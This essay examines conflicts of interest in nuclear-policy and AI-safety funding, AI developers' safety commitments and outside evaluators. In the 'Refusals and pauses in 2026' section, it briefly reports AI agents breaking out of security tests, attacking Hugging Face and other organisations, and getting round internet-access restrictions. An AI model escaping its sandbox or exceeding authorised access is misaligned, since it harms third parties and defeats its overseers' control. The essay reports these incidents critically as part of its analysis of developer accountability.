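Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, researchers at Sciences Po in Paris, studied who funds nuclear weapons analysis for *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022). They surveyed the funding sources of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks and interviewed analysts and grant managers. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, they report that all 45 think tanks acknowledged receiving money from companies that make nuclear weapons, from governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, or from both. Donors who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons gave very little by comparison.

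The figure of 45 out of 45 is less informative than it sounds. The American, British and French governments all rely on nuclear deterrence, so a think tank in Washington, London or Paris could qualify by taking one small grant from its own government. Most think tanks do not publish the exact size of the donations they receive, so the survey could not reliably distinguish those that got 2 per cent of their income this way from those that got 60 per cent. The sample also included no think tanks without such funding for comparison.

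In the interviews, most of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves, by adjusting an argument or avoiding a topic, so as not to offend current or future funders. All of them thought this was a serious problem for the field, and several feared that bold proposals for disarmament would scare donors away. Direct censorship was rare, although one analyst lost an entire project after a major funder intervened. Egeland and Pelopidas also describe a contractor-funded project that ended with the think tank recommending the purchase of military hardware sold by the contractor.

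A grant manager at a company that helps to make nuclear weapon systems said it funded think tanks to improve its "brand", and in the hope that they would hesitate to say anything that might harm it. The manager was "not that interested in the research and analysis they produce".

Self-censorship almost certainly happens, because few people would falsely confess to it. The interviews cannot show how common it is across the field, since analysts with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The term also covers everything from burying a finding to softening the wording.

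Egeland and Pelopidas think that donors matter most through their choice of whom to fund. Their study cannot really test this, since it looked at the think tanks at a single point in time. To show that money had moved the debate, one would need to find that institutes changed their views after a new donor arrived, or that those in favour of disarmament shrank for lack of money. (The European Research Council funds Pelopidas's programme, which refuses money from both the nuclear weapons industry and anti-nuclear activists.)

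Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) brought the research to a wider audience. Its publisher, the Quincy Institute, is also a donation-funded think tank. "Rampant" fairly describes how common these conflicts are, but the study provides much less information about how far they change what think tanks conclude.

### The MacArthur Foundation's exit

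Nuclear analysts who wanted other sources of money relied heavily on a few American foundations, above all the MacArthur Foundation, which announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field. Politico reported that the foundation had made 231 nuclear grants worth more than $100 million between 2014 and 2020, and that some programmes got over half their annual funding from it. By one estimate, it supplied around half of all non-government money for nuclear policy work.

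MacArthur's programme had aimed to end the production of uranium and plutonium usable in weapons and to eliminate existing stocks. Outside evaluators found no clear path to that goal, so the foundation made a last round of grants and turned to other causes. This was a defensible response to evidence, and nobody seems to have pressured MacArthur into it. But organisations that were also working on arms control, or training young specialists, lost their largest donor because it had given up on a different goal. They were still looking for replacements when Russia invaded Ukraine the next year. Smaller donors such as Longview Philanthropy made up only part of the loss.

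MacArthur's exit probably also made think tanks more dependent on the donors Egeland and Pelopidas worry about. Suppose a think tank got half its income from foundations and half from arms companies and governments, and MacArthur supplied half of the foundation money. After MacArthur left, the share from arms companies and governments would rise from half to two-thirds, even if they gave no more than before.

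### Coefficient Giving and PauseAI US

AI safety has relied on one donor at least as heavily. Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, began as a way for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, to give away his fortune. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* says the organisation was funding AI safety before OpenAI existed. Informal estimates have usually put its share of the field's philanthropic funding at more than half, though nobody keeps complete accounts.

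It also has close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. According to an Associated Press report on KSL, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. They have not named the nonprofit. If it still holds the shares and uses them to pay for grants, the money available will rise and fall with Anthropic's value.

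Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a protest group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI. She has accused Coefficient of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Elmore has an obvious interest in the matter. So does Transformer, which reported the accusation and whose main funder is Coefficient, though in this case it published criticism of that funder.

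Coefficient told Transformer that it wanted to move more philanthropic money "off the sidelines" and was increasingly working with donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that Coefficient might grow a lot but that there was plenty of room for other funders and approaches. Neither statement explains why it hasn't funded PauseAI US.

A pause would cost Anthropic money, but a funder could reject the idea for other reasons, such as thinking it unattainable or fearing that protests would discredit the field. Coefficient's record gives some support to both explanations. It has long paid for campaigns that publicly shame food companies into giving up cages for hens, so it has no general objection to confrontation. But those campaigns had won many corporate pledges that it could count, and protests against AI have no comparable record. Coefficient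 also gave millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm later co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Anthropic helped weaken. These grants are hard to reconcile with the idea that Coefficient simply serves Anthropic, though it made the main ones before the bill existed.

It would help to know how Coefficient treats researchers who argue quietly for a pause and protesters who ask only for audits. If it funded the protesters and turned down the researchers, its objection would be to the demand for a pause, though that could still be honest disagreement. To show that Anthropic's interests were behind the objection, one would want internal documents, or evidence that the policy changed as the stake became more valuable.

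A group has good reason to accept donors who share its outlook, because nobody else may be willing to pay. Few governments or foundations took catastrophic risk from AI seriously in 2015. A rule against accepting money from people who did would have left the field with almost nothing, just as the NAACP would have had no large donor in 1922 without the Garland Fund. A group that exists only because of Coefficient had no earlier agenda for Coefficient to divert. The danger comes later, if the group reaches a conclusion that its original donor dislikes and has nobody else to ask for money.

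### Donations from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's own founders and employees may soon give far more than Coefficient does. When the company floated on the stock market in 2026, it reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, a commitment that the Associated Press report on KSL valued at $112 billion at the offering price. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer had put the same pledge at $37.8 billion. Anthropic also plans to set aside 5 per cent of its shares for a public benefit fund, which would be worth another $75 billion at the flotation valuation, and it matches employees' gifts of shares. (The Lilly Endowment helps to fund the Associated Press's coverage of philanthropy.)

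Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The founders can give to any cause, and charities working on poverty and animal welfare are also hoping for a share. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027, and the price could fall before then. But AI safety is a small field. If 1 per cent of the founders' $112 billion went to it over ten years, that would be $112 million a year, about equal to informal estimates of all philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024.

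So many new donors ought to make the field less dependent on Coefficient. How much less depends on whether they would act independently of one another. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the shares, $s_i$, that each party holds, in this case the share of a group's income that comes from each donor:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

A group with a single donor has an index of 1. With ten equal donors, the index is $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.10$, so the funding looks diverse. But if eight of the ten hold most of their wealth in Anthropic shares, and those eight are counted as one donor who provides 80 per cent of the income, the index rises to $0.8^2 + 2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.66$. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal, independent donors, which falls from 10 to about 1.5.

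Counting the eight shareholders as one donor makes sense if the concern is the group's exposure to the share price. If the price halved and they cut their gifts in proportion, the group would lose 40 per cent of its income, whereas the loss of any one donor would cost it 10 per cent. It makes less sense if the concern is the group's dependence on their opinions, because the eight can disagree about which groups deserve money. Let $\rho$ stand for how closely they act together, from 0 (complete independence) to 1 (complete unity). The index is then $0.10 + 0.56\rho$. With $\rho$ at 0.5, it is 0.38, the equivalent of about 2.6 equal donors.

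A stake in Anthropic does not determine a donor's views on AI. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, organised the letter. But Tallinn had worried about AI for years before he invested. Anthropic's employees chose to join a company that builds frontier models, so probably fewer of them think that nobody should build such models. Employees who donate may also rely on the same few advisers. Coefficient, for example, invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join funds for causes it has already researched. If many of them accept, the number of donors in the field will grow much more than the number of people deciding where the money goes.

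Groups that rely on these donors would also be exposed to a collapse, as those that relied on the FTX Future Fund were in 2022. Some never received the grants they were promised, and some had to return money they had been given. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that creditors would not be able to reclaim gifts from Anthropic's staff in this way, because the staff earned their shares legitimately. (Kaufman has donated to Transformer's publisher.) Groups could still lose future funding.

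The conflict of interest is worst for nonprofits that might review Anthropic's safety claims, since these nonprofits also need the company's permission to test its models. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 says that outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has acknowledged that employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could appear to meet the requirement while getting most of its income from people who own many. Even if nobody threatened the reviewer, its director could work out that a damaging report might lower the share price and therefore next year's donations.

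Employees could weaken this link by selling their shares first and committing the cash for several years through a fund whose managers have no ties to the company. A reviewer's income would then not depend on the share price or on whether the employees liked its latest report. The reviewer would still have to satisfy the fund's managers to have its grant renewed, so it would matter a good deal who appointed them.

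## Working inside and alongside AI developers

Many people who fear advanced AI work for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and some founded one. Opponents of nuclear power, by contrast, did not start reactor companies, so people who build a technology because they think it is dangerous need a good argument for building it.

### The argument for careful developers

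The usual argument has four premises:

- Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
- Careful developers at the frontier can improve research, industry norms and law.
- These gains outweigh the harm from adding a competitor.
- The developer will keep its priorities under commercial pressure.

Someone deciding whether to join an existing AI developer can worry less than a founder about increasing competition, since one more engineer adds little to it. But she depends even more on the company keeping its priorities, because she has less control over them.

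The number of rivals is the best reason to think somebody will build powerful AI anyway. When Anthropic began in 2021, Google, OpenAI and Meta were already developing large models, and Chinese companies have since come close to the frontier. However, people worried about safety helped create this race. Dario Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic worked on OpenAI's GPT-3, which in 2020 showed other companies how much they could gain just by making language models larger. Google invented the underlying design but did not release a public chatbot until after ChatGPT succeeded. Without the safety-minded researchers, powerful AI would probably still have come, but perhaps some years later.

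The reason for joining a race can also disappear while people are still in it. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near having one, and Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else stayed.

Good evidence supports the claim that careful developers improve research and norms. Some experiments need access to a model's internal workings, which developers rarely give to outsiders. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy also set an example. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and say that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But safety research can also speed up the technology. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about safety, showed how to train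 AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. The method later helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell. And companies that copy a leader's stricter policy may also relax theirs when the leader does.

Whether the gains outweigh the added competition depends on numbers that nobody knows, but a simple model shows how they interact. Let $q$ be the chance that the careful developer is the one to build the system that matters, $s$ the fraction by which its care would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and $x$ the fraction by which extra competition raises that risk for everyone. Its presence reduces the overall risk only if

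$$(1+x)(1-qs) < 1$$

If the careful developer has a one-in-four chance of building the system and would halve the risk, then $qs$ is 0.125, and the benefit disappears once competition raises the risk by about 14 per cent. A risk of 10 per cent could therefore rise to about 11.4 per cent before the developer did net harm. The model leaves out any influence the developer has on rivals' safety practices, which would help its case. It also treats $q$ and $x$ as separate, but a company has to stay near the front to have much chance of building the system first, and staying there pushes its rivals to hurry.

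The last premise, that a developer will keep its priorities, has some support from company structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance profit against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members own no shares in the company chooses most of its directors. Its staff also have scarce skills and could leave if the company abandoned its purpose. But training frontier models costs billions of dollars, and investors mostly provide it because they expect a return. Both OpenAI and Anthropic published their early commitments, so outsiders can compare them with what the companies did later.

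### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's founders announced it in 2015 as a non-profit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2019 its leaders had decided that donations would never pay for enough computing power. They created a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their stake for the first investors. The non-profit would get whatever remained after all the investors had reached their caps.

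In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but the staff's threat to resign forced it to take him back. The board's legal power to dismiss him was not enough to keep him out, because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire all the staff and had the money and computers to employ them. Six months later, OpenAI dissolved a team it had set up to work on controlling far more capable AI and had promised a fifth of its computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

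In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) reports that former employees and academics objected. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities there, had questions. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the proposal to end the non-profit's control, and both attorneys general approved the final plan, according to Built In's *OpenAI's For-Profit Era Begins. Can It Stay True to Its Mission?*

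OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received a 27 per cent stake worth about $135 billion and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and that the deal removed long-standing limits on raising capital. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the stake of the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, at about $130 billion. These figures imply a value of $500 billion for OpenAI and a 26 per cent stake for the Foundation.

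The Foundation received a very valuable stake but lost its claim to everything above the caps. Under the old rules, if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, most of the additional money would eventually have gone to the non-profit, which the founders had created with that kind of success in mind. Now the non-profit will get about a quarter of it, plus some extra shares if the company's value reaches a set milestone.

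The Foundation has formally kept a good deal of control. OpenAI says the Foundation still controls the company and that both have the same mission. Before the deal, OpenAI promised that the new company's charter would require safety decisions to be "guided by this mission". A committee of the Foundation can also halt the release of a model. But most of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board too, so they would largely be overseeing themselves.

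OpenAI's history counts against the premise that a developer will keep its priorities. Its leaders changed its structure in 2019 and again in 2025, and both changes made it easier to raise money. They can reply that OpenAI had to stay at the frontier to serve its mission. That may be true, but the same reply would justify almost any concession to investors. The non-profit still has control partly because two public officials took an interest. The officials could do so only because the founders had set up a charity, so the original structure did have some effect.

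### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which sorted models into AI Safety Levels according to how dangerous their capabilities were. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below, and Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards. In a statement for the British government's AI summit that autumn, Anthropic described the levels as if-then rules under which it would not release a model with certain dangerous capabilities, or train a more powerful one, until the safeguards were ready. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by calling the policy a public commitment of this kind.

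The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 was very different.

| | Policy of September 2023 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No general pledge to pause |
| If rivals are less careful | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency | Adopt the strongest safeguards only if rivals do too, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
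| Future safety levels | Define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models | Specify safeguards only for the next level of capability |
| Reporting | Describe each significant new model | Also publish an overall Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic had begun to loosen the policy earlier. Williams and Freund point out that the second version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. (OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025.) Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released its first ASL-3 model without the full definition of ASL-4 it had promised. An October 2024 revision had removed the promise, but the company left this out of its main list of changes and showed it only in a marked-up copy linked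 from the same page.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the new policy: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold; governments had acted slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation; and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that if it slowed down and others did not, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause.

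These reasons do not all support dropping the pledge. If the tests are unclear, a cautious company has reason to pause more often or to write better tests. The argument about competition is the one that supports the change, and Anthropic knew about competition in 2023. A company under commercial pressure would also find that argument the most attractive. This falls well short of showing capture, since nobody seems to have published evidence that investors asked for the change. But it is hard to describe the change as learning when Anthropic knew so much of the reason for it at the start.

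Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, disagrees with much of this. He has written that the policy was always a first attempt, that binding promises about a fast-changing technology can force a company to do things that don't reduce risk, and that a voluntary pause was never a main aim. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Some critics say that Anthropic's employees repeatedly assured them that the pledge was firm, and that people chose jobs because of it. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples.

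Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mainly because dropping the pledge made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to think that an honest statement of what the company would do was better than a promise it would not keep. Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He objected that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments and would now release a model whenever it found its own arguments good enough.

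Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the new Risk Reports, because the company was revealing alarming things it could have kept quiet. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that for eleven months the filters meant to stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons had not run on conversations with contractors, a serious lapse described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse also shows why self-reporting is not enough, since the gap had already lasted nine months in February, when Anthropic named these filters among the old policy's successes.

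The new policy may have faced a harder test in November. It sets a threshold for AI that can compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR, the non-profit evaluator, then reported that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not present this as its official view, as saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. She may be wrong, since the policy and METR use different baseline periods and METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times.

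Under the old policy, crossing that line would have required security that Karnofsky thought the company could not achieve in time without something close to a pause. Anthropic would have had to stop, or say publicly that it was using its exception for less careful rivals. The new policy requires it to pursue the goals in its published safety plan. If Cotra is right, Anthropic dropped its pledge less than nine months before reaching the situation the pledge was written for.

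### Refusals and pauses in 2026

Some of what developers did in 2026 suggests the opposite. An action is better evidence of a company's priorities if the company gave something up to take it and if nobody outside was pushing for it.

The clearest case is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which reached a crisis in the week the company dropped the pledge. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

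Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth up to $200 million, but the label could have cost it far more. The government was pressing it to give in, so official pressure cannot explain the refusal. Public and staff opinion might explain part of it, since Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store and giving in would have angered many of the company's staff. Even so, this is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a serious cost to keep a commitment. But this commitment concerned how a customer could use a model and did not require Anthropic to hold back from building a more powerful one.

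The training pauses that summer did require this, but only temporarily. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

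Outside pressure explains much of this. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, and any company whose product breaks into other people's computers has legal reasons to stop it. OpenAI also seems to have given up little, since it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run.

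OpenAI's actions later that month look more expensive. After an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access on 20 September, the company said it would pause all other training and testing that involved tools for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI was by then under pressure from a Senate investigation. But nobody outside the company could have seen those test results, and a company that cared only about sales might have released the model with a warning.

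Employees had also been pressing for change. In July 2026 staff at AI developers published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei titled an essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The similar titles suggest that the staff had some influence on him, although the summer's incidents would have given any chief executive a reason to write about the pace of development. Signing such a letter takes more courage at a company whose chief executive is not about to agree with it.

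Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work within companies, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, the step least likely to slow it down. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) pointed out that Amodei made his appeal during the period in which, according to METR, Anthropic's development roughly doubled in speed.

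A developer that will slow down only if everyone does may sincerely want a slower pace, or may have found a way to ask for one without giving anything up. Whether it supports binding rules helps to show which is true. In the spring, Williams and Freund complained that Anthropic was pushing for regulation less than its own argument required. The Decoder reported that in June Amodei called for compulsory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. These measures would be expensive for Anthropic if they became law, but it risks little by calling for them while Congress is unlikely to pass them.

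### Evaluators inside the company

METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by a former OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano. It relies on donations and has accepted free use of developers' models, but it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations. This removes one way for a company to influence its findings. But METR needs a company's agreement to study an unreleased model or interview the people who built it, and no American law gives it a right to do either. An evaluator's reports are much less useful without this access, so even an evaluator that takes no money from developers has a reason not to upset them.

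So far, METR has not behaved as if this worried it much. In the spring of 2026 it examined a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response. METR (2026) published a second review to cover them but advised readers to rely on the first, which assessed the report as METR had originally received it. Five months later Anthropic gave METR far more access, so the public disagreement had not ended their relationship. METR has yet to publish a finding that would force a company to delay a profitable model, which would be a much harder test of the relationship.

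Under an arrangement that began in October, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

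Most of the other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But six people who work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers depend on it operationally. Accenture, also an evaluator, has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to large businesses, which is in tension with the condition on financial dependence.

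METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redactions can matter. METR stated its main conclusions freely but disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the work had begun well before the new arrangement and was separate from it. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could show other companies how to go faster. That worry is legitimate, though a company that simply wanted to protect trade secrets would say the same. Because readers cannot see the missing evidence, they have to trust METR, which is better than having to trust Anthropic.

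The study probably did Anthropic less harm than one might expect. It alarmed people who fear that AI will soon improve itself without much human help. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may have been pleased to read that its technology was improving twice as fast as before. The contractor lapse is closer to the kind of finding a company would rather hide, and Anthropic published it itself.

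Outside pressure partly explains the offer to host evaluators. Amodei made it after a summer of embarrassing incidents, but more than two weeks before the White House accord committed the companies to outside audits. If evaluators use their access to report something damaging, the offer will do his company more harm and will be easier to judge.

An experiment in India suggests what a better system might look like. Factories in Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly selected some of the factories for a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other inspectors to recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to wrongly report that a factory met the standard, and the factories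 then reduced their pollution.

The new system changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each helped. METR already operates without developers' money, so the lesson for AI is mostly about who picks the evaluator and whether anyone checks the evaluator's work. A law could give a public body the power to assign evaluators and guarantee them access. That body might be captured too, but a company could no longer end an awkward evaluation by declining to renew it.

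### People who change sides

Staff often move between safety groups, developers, funders and government. Critics say this lets developers win over the people who should be watching them, while supporters say it gives safety groups influence inside companies. A single move can do both, so it helps to assess how much people influence a developer they join separately from how loyal they stay to it after they leave.

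The Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of outsiders influencing a developer. Anthropic credited the idea to Christiano and the team that became METR, and thanked the team for substantial advice on the first version. Their proposal became the company's rules and, later, a model for legislation. METR would therefore be reviewing the company's work under a policy it had helped to shape. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the same idea in 2023, while at Open Philanthropy. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and then spent about a year pushing for the revision that removed the pledge to pause.

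One could read this as a critic being absorbed by the institution he had meant to restrain. Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president gives him both a personal and a large financial interest in the company. But METR's original 2023 proposal had already suggested that companies might need an exception if less careful rivals kept going, and Karnofsky held a similar view before he joined. His opinion of binding commitments did change, and he says this was because he watched how the old policy worked in practice. People inside a company can see things that outsiders cannot, but they also spend their days with colleagues who share its problems, which is how James Kwak thought cultural capture works. Karnofsky's writing cannot show which of these influences mattered more, and he may not know himself.

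Safety staff's influence also depends on the kind of work they do. A researcher who makes models follow instructions more reliably is improving a product, so her employer has commercial reasons to listen. A policy employee who concludes that the law should stop the company's next model is asking for something much more expensive. Safety staff can therefore have a great deal of influence over research but very little over whether the company goes ahead with a model.

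The silence of former employees is hard to interpret. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and threatened to cancel the shares of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, would not sign, although he believed that refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the practice, OpenAI abandoned it and Kokotajlo kept his shares. His refusal was strong evidence that he meant what he said about the company. Outsiders could not tell whether those who signed kept quiet because they approved of OpenAI or because the agreement required it.

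Evaluators who hope to work for a developer may be lenient towards it, but research on other industries suggests that the effect of job prospects depends on the likely employer. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) studied lawyers at the US financial markets regulator. Those who later joined law firms defending clients against the agency had, on average, been tougher in their earlier cases, perhaps to advertise their skill. In contrast, *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts at credit rating agencies gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them.

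An evaluator who leaves METR for Anthropic would be more like the rating analyst, because she would be joining a company she had assessed. Too few evaluators have made such moves so far to measure any effect on METR's reports. Requiring evaluators to wait a year before joining a company they have reviewed would reduce the temptation to favour a possible future employer. It would also make working at METR less attractive, and METR already competes for staff with companies that pay partly in shares.

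## Whether mass membership and radical groups protect independence

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to see its models cannot easily protest against that developer too. People who worry about capture therefore often want to add groups that need no such permission. Some want a large membership, whose subscriptions could replace money from a few rich donors. Others favour a division of labour, in which insiders negotiate while outsiders protest and hold the insiders to the original demand.

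### Paying members

A campaign with 20,000 members who each pay $50 a year raises $1 million and loses little if it offends any one of them, so no single member can redirect it by hinting that they might not renew. Most members also never meet officials or company staff, so they have little reason to care whether those people like them.

But members who joined for the same reason may also leave together. If dropping a demand would make 40 per cent of them cancel, the leaders face the same $400,000 loss as if a single large donor had threatened to leave. A company would find such a group hard to capture, but the group might not change its position in response to new evidence either.

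Members also can't object to funding they don't know about. The Sierra Club, an American conservation group, has an elected board and at the time counted more than a million members and supporters. Between 2007 and 2010 it accepted about $26 million for its campaign against coal, mostly from people connected with Chesapeake Energy, a gas company. Most members learned of this from TIME in 2012. By then a new director had ended the arrangement, and local chapters had come to oppose gas drilling, which made the money hard to defend. The club had its own reasons for fighting coal, so this was not clearly capture, but its large membership did not prevent it from depending on gas money.

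The example of the typographers' union suggests that members check their leaders better if they can vote them out and regularly talk to one another. Giving every member a veto, as the Clamshell Alliance did, can stop a group from deciding anything in time.

### The radical flank effect

The case for a division of labour between a movement's radical and moderate groups usually rests on the radical flank effect, which is how the radicals change support for the moderates. The effect is positive if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, and negative if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do.

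The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term in the 1980s, tested the idea on the American civil rights movement. He collected figures on the money seven organisations received from outside supporters between 1952 and 1970. The National Urban League was the most moderate of the seven and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee the most radical. In *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book, Morgan (1990) reports that the moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, while that of the two most radical groups generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that white donors had responded to the radicals by giving to the moderates.

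The timing fits, but Haines had to estimate or leave out 46 per cent of the income figures. He also credited the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims with making the moderates more acceptable, yet neither was among the seven groups. Donors can also have other reasons to give. The Ford Foundation raised its grants relating to African Americans from 2.5 per cent of its domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40 per cent in 1970. The Rockefeller Archive Center links this to new leadership and pressure from the foundation's own staff. Riots and militant speeches may have influenced those leaders and staff too, but income figures cannot show how much.

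Experiments avoid the problem of timing. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's demand (moderate or radical) and its tactics (peaceful or radical, such as dousing meat trucks in blood and entrails). The second group was always the same peaceful campaign.

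Participants who had read about radical tactics gave the peaceful animal rights group an average support score of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 5.01 among the others. In the climate experiment, the scores were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen participant who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive than a randomly chosen participant who had not about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the tactics made no difference. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by about four times as much as they increased support for the other group.

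A radical demand, by contrast, did not significantly raise support for the peaceful group in either experiment. So a group that makes extreme demands but only holds lawful marches may do little to make moderates more popular.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Nobody tried to persuade the participants that the groups were really the same, which a movement's opponents would try to do.

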